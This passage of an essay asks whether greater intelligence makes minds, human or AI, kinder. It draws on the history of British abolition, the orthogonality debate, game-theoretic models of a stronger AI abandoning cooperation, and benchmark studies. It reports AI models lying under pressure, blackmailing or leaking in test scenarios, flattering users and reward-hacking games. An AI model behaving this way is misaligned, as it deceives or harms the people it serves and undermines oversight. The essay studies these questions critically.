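All of these theories leave out the people who had most to gain from moral progress. According to Sauer, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has shown that argument alone worked poorly against slavery. Abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, and slaveholders found ways to reconcile it with inequality. When abolitionists objected to chains, dependence and beatings, defenders of slavery replied that armies used similar discipline, wives were also dependent and children were also beaten. Demands for consistency could therefore be met by leaving everyone's treatment unchanged. Anderson estimates that in the mid-nineteenth century about 95 percent of the world's people worked under some kind of compulsion, so free labour looked like the strange exception.

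Pity didn't work much better, because it fades. Anderson thinks people changed their minds because of contention, which ranges from petitions and boycotts to strikes, riots and war. People who stand up for themselves show others that they deserve respect, which a sympathetic pamphlet about their suffering can't do. Others therefore learn from contention as well as being pressured by it.

The weakness of protest as an explanation is that whether protest succeeds depends heavily on the opponent. Huemer argues that a Gandhi under Genghis Khan would most likely have been executed at once. He thinks the British gave up India because they had a conscience, but they were also nearly bankrupt after the Second World War and couldn't have governed India without Indian soldiers and clerks. In either case, protest worked on rulers who felt some shame or needed something from the protesters.

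### Accident

Some moral progress may have no deep cause. Many people follow a custom mainly because they believe their neighbours approve of it. Genital cutting can continue for centuries among parents who dislike it but don't know that most other parents do too, and it can collapse quickly once they find out. Sauer describes such collapses as "belief shocks". The timing of these reforms, and perhaps whether they happen at all, can therefore depend on who happens to speak up.

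Huemer replies that accidents don't all point in the same direction, whereas liberal reforms have on many issues. This works well against the view that everything was luck, but less well against the view that luck decided when and where reform began and that powerful countries then spread it.

### How Britain gave up slavery

Sauer's own theory combines these causes. Changes in technology, wealth and the size of societies make some improvements possible, new knowledge and arguments give people reasons to want them, movements force them through, and institutions keep them in place. Washing machines, for example, freed much of women's time, and women entered paid work and politics as the machines spread, but they still had to campaign for their rights. Sauer thinks that empathy is limited and that good institutions get around the limit. He doesn't think that individuals have become much better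 at caring for strangers.

British abolition shows how the causes can fit together, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that morality follows economic interest. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when its sugar colonies had stopped mattering much to its economy. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) seriously weakened that view with trade figures showing that the slave colonies were still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and that they were at least as important to British commerce as they had been for most of the previous century. In 1999 the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years. The figure depends on what one counts as a cost, but even a quarter of it would be a lot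 for a country to spend on helping foreigners.

A state did make large sacrifices for a moral cause, but that doesn't show that people had become better at reasoning. The Quakers in Pennsylvania who protested against slavery in 1688 already appealed to the Golden Rule, an argument anybody could follow. But Quakers in Philadelphia did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776.

Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) argues that the American War of Independence largely explains why British people who had long disliked the slave trade began to act against it in the 1780s. During the quarrel, each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and slavery was an easy example to cite. After losing the war, Britons worried about the moral reputation of their empire, and opposing the slave trade became a way to improve it. The war also separated the slaveholders of the Caribbean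 from those of Virginia and Carolina, who together would have been a much stronger lobby. If Britain had kept its American colonies, the movement might have started much later, or failed.

The abolition movement drew its organisers from religious groups. Nine of the twelve men who formed the London abolition committee in 1787 were Quakers, and they had a network of correspondents across the country. Evangelical Anglicans such as William Wilberforce argued their case in Parliament. Religion also gave people who agreed with one another a place to meet every week. But it can't explain the turn against slavery alone, since slaveholders were Christians too, and the Book of Exodus permits a master to beat a slave within limits.

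The committee used public opinion to put pressure on Parliament. In 1792 the House of Commons received 519 petitions against the slave trade with about 390,000 signatures, most of them from people who could not vote. Perhaps 300,000 people gave up sugar from the West Indies. The Commons voted to end the trade gradually, the Lords delayed, and then war with revolutionary France made every kind of reform look dangerous. The campaign recovered partly because its supporters hid their aim. In 1806 they got Parliament to forbid British ships to supply slaves to enemy colonies, and presented the ban mainly as a way to hurt the French. The ban ended a large part of the trade, and full abolition followed a year later.

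Enslaved people themselves did much to end British slavery. In 1791 those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began the revolt that created Haiti. It frightened British politicians away from reform in the short run, but it also showed that importing more Africans into a sugar island could be very dangerous. At the end of 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans, led by a Baptist deacon named Samuel Sharpe, stopped work and then rebelled. They killed 14 white people, and the authorities killed more than 500 enslaved people, many by execution after the fighting. Planters also burned down chapels, and missionaries sailed home to tell British churchgoers about it. In 1833 petitions with more than a million signatures reached Parliament, where the planters had lost many allies in a recent reform. Parliament voted that year to free about 800,000 people.

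Enslaved people in Jamaica had also revolted in 1760, in similar circumstances. Hundreds of them died, and the colony responded with harsher laws. Nobody in Britain was organising against slavery then, and there was no sympathetic public to hear of the revolt. The argument of 1688 had no movement to support it. By 1832 there were arguments, chapels, petitions and rebels all at once. One country's history can't prove that all of these were necessary, but it makes it hard to believe that reasoning caused most of the change.

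Parliament's kindness also had limits. It paid £20 million in compensation, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending, all of it to slave owners. Most of the freed people had to keep working for their former masters without pay until 1838.

Sauer, following Anderson, adds that free labour had to be shown to work in practice, and cites comparisons of sugar production by free Jamaicans and enslaved Cubans. The economic argument is doubtful, since Jamaica's sugar output fell by about half in the years after full freedom, while Cuba's kept growing. But emancipation did show that 800,000 people could become free without the massacres and collapse planters had predicted, and that may have mattered more to countries still deciding whether to abolish slavery.

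### What each explanation predicts

Consider a superintelligence that is secure, rich and has no need of humans. The theories disagree about how it would treat us:

| Explanation | What produced kindness | What it predicts for such a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Escalator of reason (Singer) | People had to justify themselves to one another | Kind if it wants to justify itself to us, but nothing would force it to |
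| Moral insight (Huemer) | A few people saw moral truths and persuaded the rest | It would know what is right, and be kind if that moved it |
| Safety and wealth (Inglehart and Welzel; Buchanan and Powell) | People without enemies or hunger could afford to include outsiders | Kind, if it has any concern for us to begin with |
| Trade | It paid to treat strangers well, and this became a habit | Indifferent, unless the habit survives |
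| Strong states (Elias) | Rulers punished violence, and restraint became a habit | Indifferent, unless the habit survives |
| Church and family (Henrich) | People without clans learned to deal fairly with strangers | Depends on how it was brought up, not on how intelligent it is |
| Energy (Morris) | Values came to suit the economy | Values that suit an economy without human workers |
| Resistance (Anderson) | The oppressed made others respect them | Indifferent, because we would have little to press it with |
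| Accident | Politics happened to favour reformers | No prediction |

The table gives the argument from intelligence less support than its defenders would like, since only Singer's and Huemer's explanations make intelligence the main cause, and each needs an extra assumption about what the machine wants. The rows on trade and states are more encouraging because they allow for habits. A machine would presumably depend on its makers for some time, and the dispositions it acquired then might persist after it no longer needed its makers, just as Henrich's market-goers were generous to strangers who couldn't repay them.

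Wealth and security give a more interesting reason for hope. Suppose the value to you of an extra pound is one divided by your income, so it matters less the more you have. Let *w* again be the weight you give to someone else's good compared with your own. If your income is *y* and you give a pound to someone with income *h*, you lose 1/*y* in value and their gain is worth *w*/*h* to you, so you will give it if *w* is greater than *h*/*y*. If you live on £40,000 and the other person on £2,000, *w* has to be above one twentieth. If your income is £4 million, *w* only has to be above one two-thousandth. A superintelligence that controlled a million times our resources would be generous even if it cared about us only a few millionths as much as about itself.

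But if *w* is zero, no amount of wealth is enough. Jamaica's planters were among the richest people in the British Empire, and their money did not make them generous to the people they owned. The calculation also assumes that each extra pound matters less than the last. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible would value its billionth ton of steel as highly as its first, so having more steel would not make it more willing to leave us any.

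## Why the human pattern may not carry over to AI

However rich a superintelligence became, it would share with us only if *w* was above zero, meaning that it already cared about us at least a little. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might lead a machine to treat people well. The machine might find that good treatment serves its other goals, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge these routes either insufficient or unlikely unless somebody deliberately designs the machine to take them. Humans start out with some concern for one another, which learning and argument have been able to extend.

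### Sympathy came before schools

The surveys, laboratory games and historical trends all concern humans. People are born with the makings of sympathy and guilt, and soon care a great deal about what others think of them. In 2006 the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that 18-month-olds would hand back objects an adult had dropped, even without praise or reward.

Hall argued that because our genes have hardly changed in forty thousand years, better ideas must explain why we behave better. But we can't learn from history how much our genes contribute to good behavior if they stayed the same throughout. If a gardener sows the same seed every spring and waters it a little more each year, her harvest may grow because of the extra water, but it still depends on the seed. Similarly, the historical record shows at most how better ideas affect creatures with our genes.

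Hall comes close to conceding that the human pattern may not carry over to AI. He says a conscience has two parts, the innate moral equipment of the mind and an ethic inherited from one's culture. An AI made entirely of human ideas would have only the second part, unless its builders also supplied the first.

One of Hall's own examples shows how much the innate part may matter. Psychologists at Newcastle University put a picture of either flowers or somebody's eyes above the price list in a department where people paid for coffee on trust. They collected nearly three times as much money in the weeks with the eyes. Nobody had learned anything about honesty from one week to the next, and Hall thinks the picture switched on an honesty mechanism in the brain. Later experiments with pictures of eyes have had mixed results, so the real effect may be much smaller. But if people are honest partly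 because they evolved to worry about being watched, a machine without that worry needs some other reason to be honest.

The best reply is that a machine would also lack our worst motives. Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces the urge to dominate to natural selection, which favoured animals that won the competition for scarce resources. Language models did not evolve this way. Developers and users keep the models they find useful, and Heylighen thinks this selects for submissiveness, to the point of flattery. If he is right, people who imagine AI as a tyrant are projecting our evolutionary history onto it.

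This should make us worry less about malice, but a machine can do harm without it, just as a builder who drains a pond harms the frogs without holding a grudge against them. An obedient machine is also only as good as the person giving the orders. Heylighen worries about criminals who ask for help and about chatbots that agree with deluded users until the users harm themselves. A machine that aims to please the customer has the same motive as the garage mechanic, and that motive doesn't protect anyone else.

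### Judging a goal by the goal itself

Dung argues that a machine with a bad final goal could grow intelligent enough to understand its mistake perfectly, as optimists expect, and still have no reason to correct it.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who warn about AI use "intelligence" in two senses when they claim that a superintelligence would escape our control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Escaping our control would take general intelligence, which in humans includes thinking about which goals are worth having. The claim about goals is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. So the pessimists' argument may switch between meanings of "intelligence", just as the optimists' argument does.

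Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In the usual warnings, such a machine could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently could not work out that one should keep promises, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why its insights would stop there. People often step back from games, as when an adult playing chess with a small child decides to lose so that both enjoy the afternoon.

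But the adult in this example already cares about the child, so when she steps back from the game, she finds something that matters to her more than winning. A player who cared only about winning could step back just as far, and might then try to win by bribing the child with sweets to resign.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives a similar answer in more general terms. The Go machine could consider the thought that killing everybody is bad. But if its only goal is to win at Go, "bad" in its planning can only mean "fewer wins", and by that meaning the thought is false. Similarly, a paperclip machine considering whether to protect ecosystems instead could compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce.

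Häggström does describe a case in which the machine would change its goal. A stronger AI that cares about ecosystems threatens to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the machine adopts its goal, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The stronger AI can read the machine's program, so it would notice a false promise. The machine agrees because doing so leads to more paperclips.

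The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal, because it would have wanted them only until it found something worthier.

This answer is correct, but it makes the claim true by definition. Engineers may never build a machine with such a clear-cut final goal, and Häggström says it is debatable whether humans have final goals at all.

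Humans do seem to revise their deepest aims, which might lead someone to expect machines to do the same. One of Dung's two replies is that our true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. A hunger striker, for example, overrides the drive to eat but still feels hungry. A problem with this reply is that it makes kindness and honesty look like mere means to biological ends.

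The other reply is better. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to do whatever earns a numerical reward. They can choose almost any reward and still get a system very good at earning it. Dung mentions game-playing systems that found ways to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Greater skill only made such a system better at a pointless activity. But these games are narrow, and Dung leaves open whether developers could train the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs with any reward, or only with some.

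### If caring is part of knowing

Some people hope that knowing right from wrong could be enough to motivate an AI to do what is right. This hope combines moral realism with moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it.

In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, 65 percent of the specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. The share who hold both views must be below 41 percent, because realists are especially likely to reject internalism.

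But Dung grants both views and is still not reassured. He takes internalism to be a claim about when we may call something a sincere moral judgment. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no pull to follow it, but they say this professor is only using moral words, not making moral judgments. If a superintelligence told us that killing is wrong and then killed us, internalists would have to conclude that it hadn't meant what it said.

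### Goals that a machine has to learn

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) replies to the goal-preservation argument by arguing that a machine could reason its way to ethics because it would begin without knowing exactly what its goals are.

Even the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" is vague. It is unclear whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips so flimsy that they snap at a touch, or paperclips nobody could ever use because all the paper and people have gone into making more of them. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its final goal is.

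Petersen argues that a final goal can be learned, because people make vague aims more precise by fitting them together with their other aims and beliefs, and they feel they are making progress when they do. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, always wanted to be happy in some sense, but he had to find out what that meant. Petersen's account answers a puzzle about how a machine could learn a final goal. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, the reason seems to depend on some deeper goal, which was the real one all along, and if it changes for no reason, it hasn't learned anything.

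Petersen then argues that a coherent agent's aims must also fit together over time. He borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who doesn't care about pain she will suffer on a future Tuesday. To save money, she books an operation without anaesthetic for a Tuesday. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will care very much and cancel, so she plans to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. A sensible agent avoids this kind of conflict with itself by taking its later selves' goals into account.

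Programs can split, merge and copy themselves, which blurs the line between a later self and somebody else. Petersen thinks a machine built to make paperclips would therefore treat its successors' goals as continuous with its own. It would also see that it stands in the same relation to its designers, and would try to work out why they wanted paperclips. The designers got their own aims partly from other people, so the machine would have no obvious place to stop tracing goals back. It would end up looking for a goal that fits with everybody's goals, and Petersen says this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

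The weak step in the argument is from knowing what one's makers wanted to wanting it too. Natural selection shaped human desires because those desires led our ancestors to have children. Yet couples who fully understand this still use contraception, without feeling that they have misunderstood their own goals. Unlike natural selection, designers have intentions. A machine could discover these and, if it were unsure of its own goal, might take them as a guide, but being intelligent would not force it to. Petersen also admits that coherence alone is not enough, citing another philosopher's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering.

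Petersen's argument doesn't cover machines with simple goals. If an engineer could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the tolerances, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal, and Petersen says we would be in serious trouble.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. His argument has roughly six steps, and someone 82 percent sure of each, given the ones before, would arrive at about the same figure. The argument gives some reason for hope, but he still wants us to proceed very carefully.

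### When the weaker side can't hit back

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others. Human cooperation developed among creatures for whom this was roughly true, so a chief who took too much from his neighbours risked being killed in his sleep.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how near-equality supports cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worthwhile when *d*, the weight a player gives to the next round, is at least 0.5, because each player gets only 1 point a round if cooperation breaks down.

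A much stronger player might still get 4 points a round after cooperation breaks down, because it can take most of what it wants or do without a partner. For this player, cooperating throughout is still worth 3/(1 − *d*), but defecting is now worth 5 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) gives 3 for cooperating and 5 − *d* for defecting. Since *d* is always less than 1, the second figure is always more than 4, so this player does better by defecting however patient it is.

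More generally, if the stronger player gets *P* points a round after a breakdown, cooperating pays when *d* is at least 2/(5 − *P*):

| Points a round after a breakdown | Lowest *d* at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | None |

A patient machine whose strength was growing could cooperate reliably for years and then suddenly lose its reason to. We could infer little about its later behavior from its good record, because a selfish machine and a benevolent one would have behaved alike until then.

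Benevolence can keep a stronger player cooperating when patience can't. Suppose the stronger player gets 3 points a round from cooperation and 4 without it, while the weaker player gets 3 from cooperation and nothing once the stronger one defects. If the stronger player values each of the weaker player's points at *w* of its own, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* a round to it. A very patient player will then keep cooperating if *w* is above one third, because 3 + 3*w* is more than 4. Greater intelligence doesn't have this effect, since it helps the player see that it gets more points without cooperation.

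Uncertainty could protect people during the years when nobody, including the machine, knows how a conflict would end. If a very patient machine thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that people could still hold it to 1 point a round, it would do better on average by cooperating. This protection would disappear as the machine learned its own strength, which a superintelligence would presumably be good at.

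Hall answers that AI would still gain from trading with us, because of comparative advantage. The principle is sound, but it guarantees the weaker party much less than it seems to. In his example of widgets and doohickeys, you give up two widgets for every doohickey you make, so you will never trade your neighbour Joe more than two widgets for one of his doohickeys. Joe makes eight doohickeys a day, so he can get at most 16 widgets for them.

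Suppose you become a thousand times faster at both jobs. You still give up two widgets for each doohickey you make, so Joe can still get at most 16 widgets a day from you, however rich you are. In the deal Hall describes, you trade 12 widgets for Joe's eight doohickeys. That deal used to save you half an hour, but now it saves you 1.8 seconds. If checking Joe's work takes longer than that, you won't bother to trade.

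The principle also doesn't ensure that 16 widgets a day will keep Joe alive. The things he needs may become more expensive if faster producers have better uses for the land and electricity. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1918 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do some jobs, but for most of them the work no longer covered the cost of hay.

A different part of Hall's argument holds up better. He expects many AIs rather than one, and he thinks that honest ones would find each other, keep detailed records of who cheats, and prosper together. He would also choose a world where everyone has to be honest over one where everyone can cheat, and most of us would too, because we can be cheated. An AI among its equals would have the same reason to prefer honesty, but one that knew it was far stronger than everyone else might prefer the world with cheating.

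So a society of AIs could well be honest among themselves. McCluskey's second claim concerns whether that honesty would extend to humans, and our treatment of farmed animals suggests that this would not happen automatically. Human courts protect people who cannot protect themselves, such as babies, but the people who run those courts love babies and were once babies themselves.

### Past the edge of the data

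All of this assumes that a superintelligence is a new kind of agent. Even if we treat it as a very intelligent person, we can't tell from human data how the trend continues, because trends that look alike among people can differ enormously at higher levels of intelligence.

Suppose, as in the example from the surveys, that kindness rises by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability. If *z* is a mind's ability in standard deviations above the average, its expected kindness is 0.2*z*. Now compare a curve that bends slightly, 0.2*z* − 0.02*z*<sup>2</sup>:

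| Ability above average | Kindness on the straight line | Kindness on the bent curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 3.00 | −1.50 |

At two standard deviations above average, the curves differ by only 0.08, and telling them apart reliably would take a good test and roughly ten thousand people. On the bent curve, kindness rises until ability is five standard deviations above average, a level about one person in 3.5 million reaches. People living with that curve would therefore see kindness rise with intelligence across nearly the whole population. At ten standard deviations the benefit is gone, and at fifteen a mind is much less kind than the average person.

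There is no special reason to believe in the bent curve, but it fits the data about as well as the line does, so the forecast depends on which one the forecaster chose.

Scientists can extrapolate successfully when they understand the cause. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they know what makes the Moon move. An optimist who knew why intelligence made people kinder, and that the same would happen in machines, could extrapolate from humans to machines despite the limits of the data. But the explanations of moral progress all need an extra assumption about the machine's goals to show that machines would become kinder too.

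The best reply is that pessimists extrapolate too. Nobody has seen a paperclip maximiser. The idea comes from decision theory, which describes ideal agents with fixed goals, and real minds may never resemble such agents, however capable they become. Häggström is somewhat cautious about extrapolating in either direction. Humans seem to reconsider their lives more than other animals do, and he says that "extrapolating wildly" from this might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more. But he regards the question as open and thinks the answer may depend on how people design the machine.

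This reply gives a good reason not to be certain of disaster, but it doesn't show that evidence about humans applies to machines. If nobody can predict what a very powerful agent will want, most people would hesitate to build one.

### What a machine could inherit from human writing

The objections look weaker if AI is not alien to us. Today's language models learn from billions of documents that people wrote, and Aaronson expected superintelligences to pick up our values along with our knowledge. Heylighen gives the fullest version of this argument and concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such models.

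An intelligent agent can't consider every possible course of action. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The agent therefore has to ignore almost everything, and the first part of Heylighen's argument is that its values determine what is worth attention. If so, no real mind could have all its intelligence first and receive its goals afterwards.

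He then argues that language models get this sense of relevance from us. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in ordinary human text. If you ask it to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will choose words such as "morally wrong", because people would normally continue the sentence that way.

The first part shows less than Heylighen thinks. Chess programs beat every human player by learning which positions are worth examining, and the values that guide their attention are about winning at chess. An intelligent agent may well need some values to tell it what matters, but they could be just as narrow.

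The second part has some experimental support. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that each of the basic moral concerns psychologists call moral foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty, corresponds to a particular direction in a model's internal activity. These directions appear during pretraining, and later training alters them. Their arrangement resembles the way people perceive morality. Pushing a model's activity along one of these directions changed its moral behavior in predictable ways.

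This is evidence that a model can learn a structured understanding of human morality from text alone, and that this understanding affects what it does. But anyone who can push a model towards care can also push it away from care. A model would also need to represent morality well just to predict text, whether or not it had anything like concern.

If models do inherit human motives, the human evidence would matter again, because the argument would need a claim only about minds built from human culture, not about every possible mind. Petersen's argument would also be stronger. A machine that tried to make thousands of half-formed human values coherent would have a far better starting point than one that began with the goal of making paperclips, and Yudkowsky himself holds that where reflection ends up depends on where it begins.

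A superintelligence might not settle on any moral position. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* argues that it could adopt conflicting goals and become unable to act. This seems especially possible for a machine that learned its goals from text by many different people.

However, if an AI inherited its kindness from human writing, the kindness would come from the text rather than from the AI's intelligence. A model trained only on what Europeans wrote before 1700 would presumably learn that slavery is normal, and a more capable model trained on that text would learn the same lesson more accurately. The optimist who relies on inheritance is therefore making a different argument, that moral progress would reach AI because people made it first and then wrote about it.

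The text also contains much besides kindness, including propaganda, crime novels and the minutes of the Wannsee conference. Heylighen thinks public documents rarely include criminal plans and usually condemn them, but to predict all the text well, a model has to be able to continue Iago's lines as readily as Desdemona's. Pretraining therefore seems to make a model able to play many characters, and later training strongly influences which of them it usually plays.

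Writing is also a better record of what people approve of than of how they behave. The ethics professors in Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey condemned eating meat far more often than professors outside philosophy did, but ate it nearly as often. A model trained on what those ethicists published would learn only their opinions. If it acted on those opinions, it might behave better than the ethicists do. But it might also learn from us that good opinions and bad habits go together.

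Learning from text differs from growing up in several ways that could matter:

- **What was there before.** A child brings evolved sympathy and fear of disapproval to everything she learns. A model begins with random numbers and the task of prediction.
- **How much it takes.** Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 18 years hears about 130 million. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is roughly 100,000 times as much language, with none of the experience of being a child.
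- **What happens after a mistake.** A girl who hits her brother sees him cry, and may lose a friend or an afternoon outdoors. When a model predicts the wrong word, the training program adjusts its parameters, in the same way for a cruel sentence as for a misplaced comma.
- **Who depends on whom.** Children spend years needing the people they learn from. A model needs electricity and engineers, but Heylighen points out that this need plays no part in its decisions.

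Heylighen accepts most of this. He says that models have "acquired preferences", picked up from others, rather than the inherent values of creatures that have to keep themselves alive. This reassures him, because a machine with no stake in its own survival has no reason to fight us for anything. But he also says that biological values get their persistence and force from the body, which a model lacks. If so, the kindness a model picks up from text may be as shallow as its ambition, and further training could remove it. His conclusion holds together only as long as nobody gives the model a strong reason to behave differently.

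Further training raises the largest doubt about inheritance. Imitating human writing is a good way to reach human skill, but it is less clear how it would take a machine far beyond that. AlphaGo learned Go partly from games between strong human players, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. A year later its makers announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. It won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

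Go is only a game, and a general intelligence may always need to learn a great deal from people. But developers already follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards models for results. The more of a superintelligence's ability came from such training, the more Dung's point about rewards would apply, and the less we could infer from its abilities about whether it had kept the concern for others expressed in human writing.

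## What AI systems show so far

We can observe how today's AI models behave, whatever they picked up from human writing and whatever later training changed. They differ greatly in ability, so if greater intelligence made any mind more benevolent, the more capable models should treat others better. Researchers have begun to check whether they do.

### Good advice

Moral competence is the easiest thing to measure. The psychologist Danica Dillion and her colleagues compared moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times*. Participants rated the model's reasoning slightly above Appiah's for morality, trustworthiness and correctness, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). They also rated it above the reasoning of a representative sample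 of Americans.

Aharoni and Fernandes (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked adults to rate moral evaluations by ordinary people and by GPT-4, an older model, without telling them that GPT-4 had written some of them. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, found a similar preference among 230 participants, who nonetheless agreed less with a judgment if they believed a machine had written it.

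These raters may have been judging the prose as much as the ethics, since language models write fluent, balanced paragraphs on most subjects. But tests with fixed answers gave similar results. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then calculated its rank correlation with other tests. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. The correlation between the capability score and ETHICS, a test of whether a model recognises everyday moral norms, was 0.82.

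Moral competence rises with capability, at least among existing models. One would expect this of systems that must represent human morality to predict human text, but it doesn't show how they act.

### Better informed, no better behaved

Ren and colleagues list "Smarter AIs will be more moral" among the intuitive arguments they call dubious. They measured models' conduct as well as their knowledge. One of their tests, MACHIAVELLI, scores how much harm and power-seeking a model chooses in text adventure games. Good conduct on this test had a correlation of −0.50 with capability, so more capable models tended to behave worse, although scores didn't differ much between models. Avoiding sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe, had a correlation of −0.67 with capability.

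*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates lying from being wrong by comparing what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when simply asked. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power knew more facts but lied more, with a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. A model can only lie about things it knows, so some of the decline in honesty may come from larger models knowing more.

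These correlations depend a good deal on which models the researchers choose. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models in fictional situations where they could blackmail somebody or leak information. Mistral Large did one or the other in 85 percent of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1 percent. Across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, those with better scores on knowledge tests tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. When the researchers added newer models, bringing the total to 40, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and the uncertainty is wide enough that the true correlation could be negative or zero.

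Among models from the same developer, the correlations varied in sign and averaged −0.14 for blackmail and leaking. They averaged 0.26 for refusing harmful requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. Models with similar capability scores but different developers often behaved very differently.

Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. With seven models, they found a strong trade-off between two safety tests, a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew sets of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Impressions based on the few models a person happens to use can mislead in the same way.

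Some tests also rate a model as safe when it may only be incapable of doing harm. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues ran, gives a model harmful tasks and counts it as safe if it doesn't complete them. Of the 18 models they compared on it, the one rated safest was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scored only 30 percent on a hard science test where o3-mini scored 77 percent. It may have refused the tasks, or it may have tried and failed.

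More recent comparisons show no clearer trend. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests whether models can apply human rights to particular people's lives, and scores them on capability and on avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had by far the highest capability score of the 15 models, but it avoided harm barely better than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was more than a point lower.

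Larger models don't consistently resist misuse better than smaller ones, either. According to *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), they do in Google's Gemma family, but they resist it worse in the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families.

### Games without a second chance

Extra seconds of thought made almost no difference to people's generosity, but extra reasoning can have a very large effect on language models. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Each model played three games 100 times: a dictator game, a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and a public goods game in which four players can pay into a pot that doubles and is then shared equally.

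| Model | Average share given in the dictator game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Paid in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
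| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The dictator game is the best test of kindness here because the recipient can't respond. In all four model families, the version with reasoning gave less than the one without. But the reasoning models still gave between 28 and 42 percent, while people in such experiments give about 28 percent on average, so they seem ungenerous only in comparison with models that split evenly. In the other two games, cooperation collapsed in the OpenAI and Google models but hardly changed in Claude, so reasoning alone doesn't produce the collapse.

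Li and Shirado also kept the model fixed and varied how much it reasoned. GPT-4o contributed to the pot 96 percent of the time when it answered at once and 33 percent of the time when it worked through 15 steps. This is a cleaner comparison, but GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step included the instruction to "ensure self-interest", which would probably lead a person to contribute less too.

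Another reason for caution is that these games appear in many economics textbooks, where the right answer is to defect. A model that reasons carefully may defect because it treats the game as an exam question, so its choice doesn't necessarily show that it would act selfishly in real situations.

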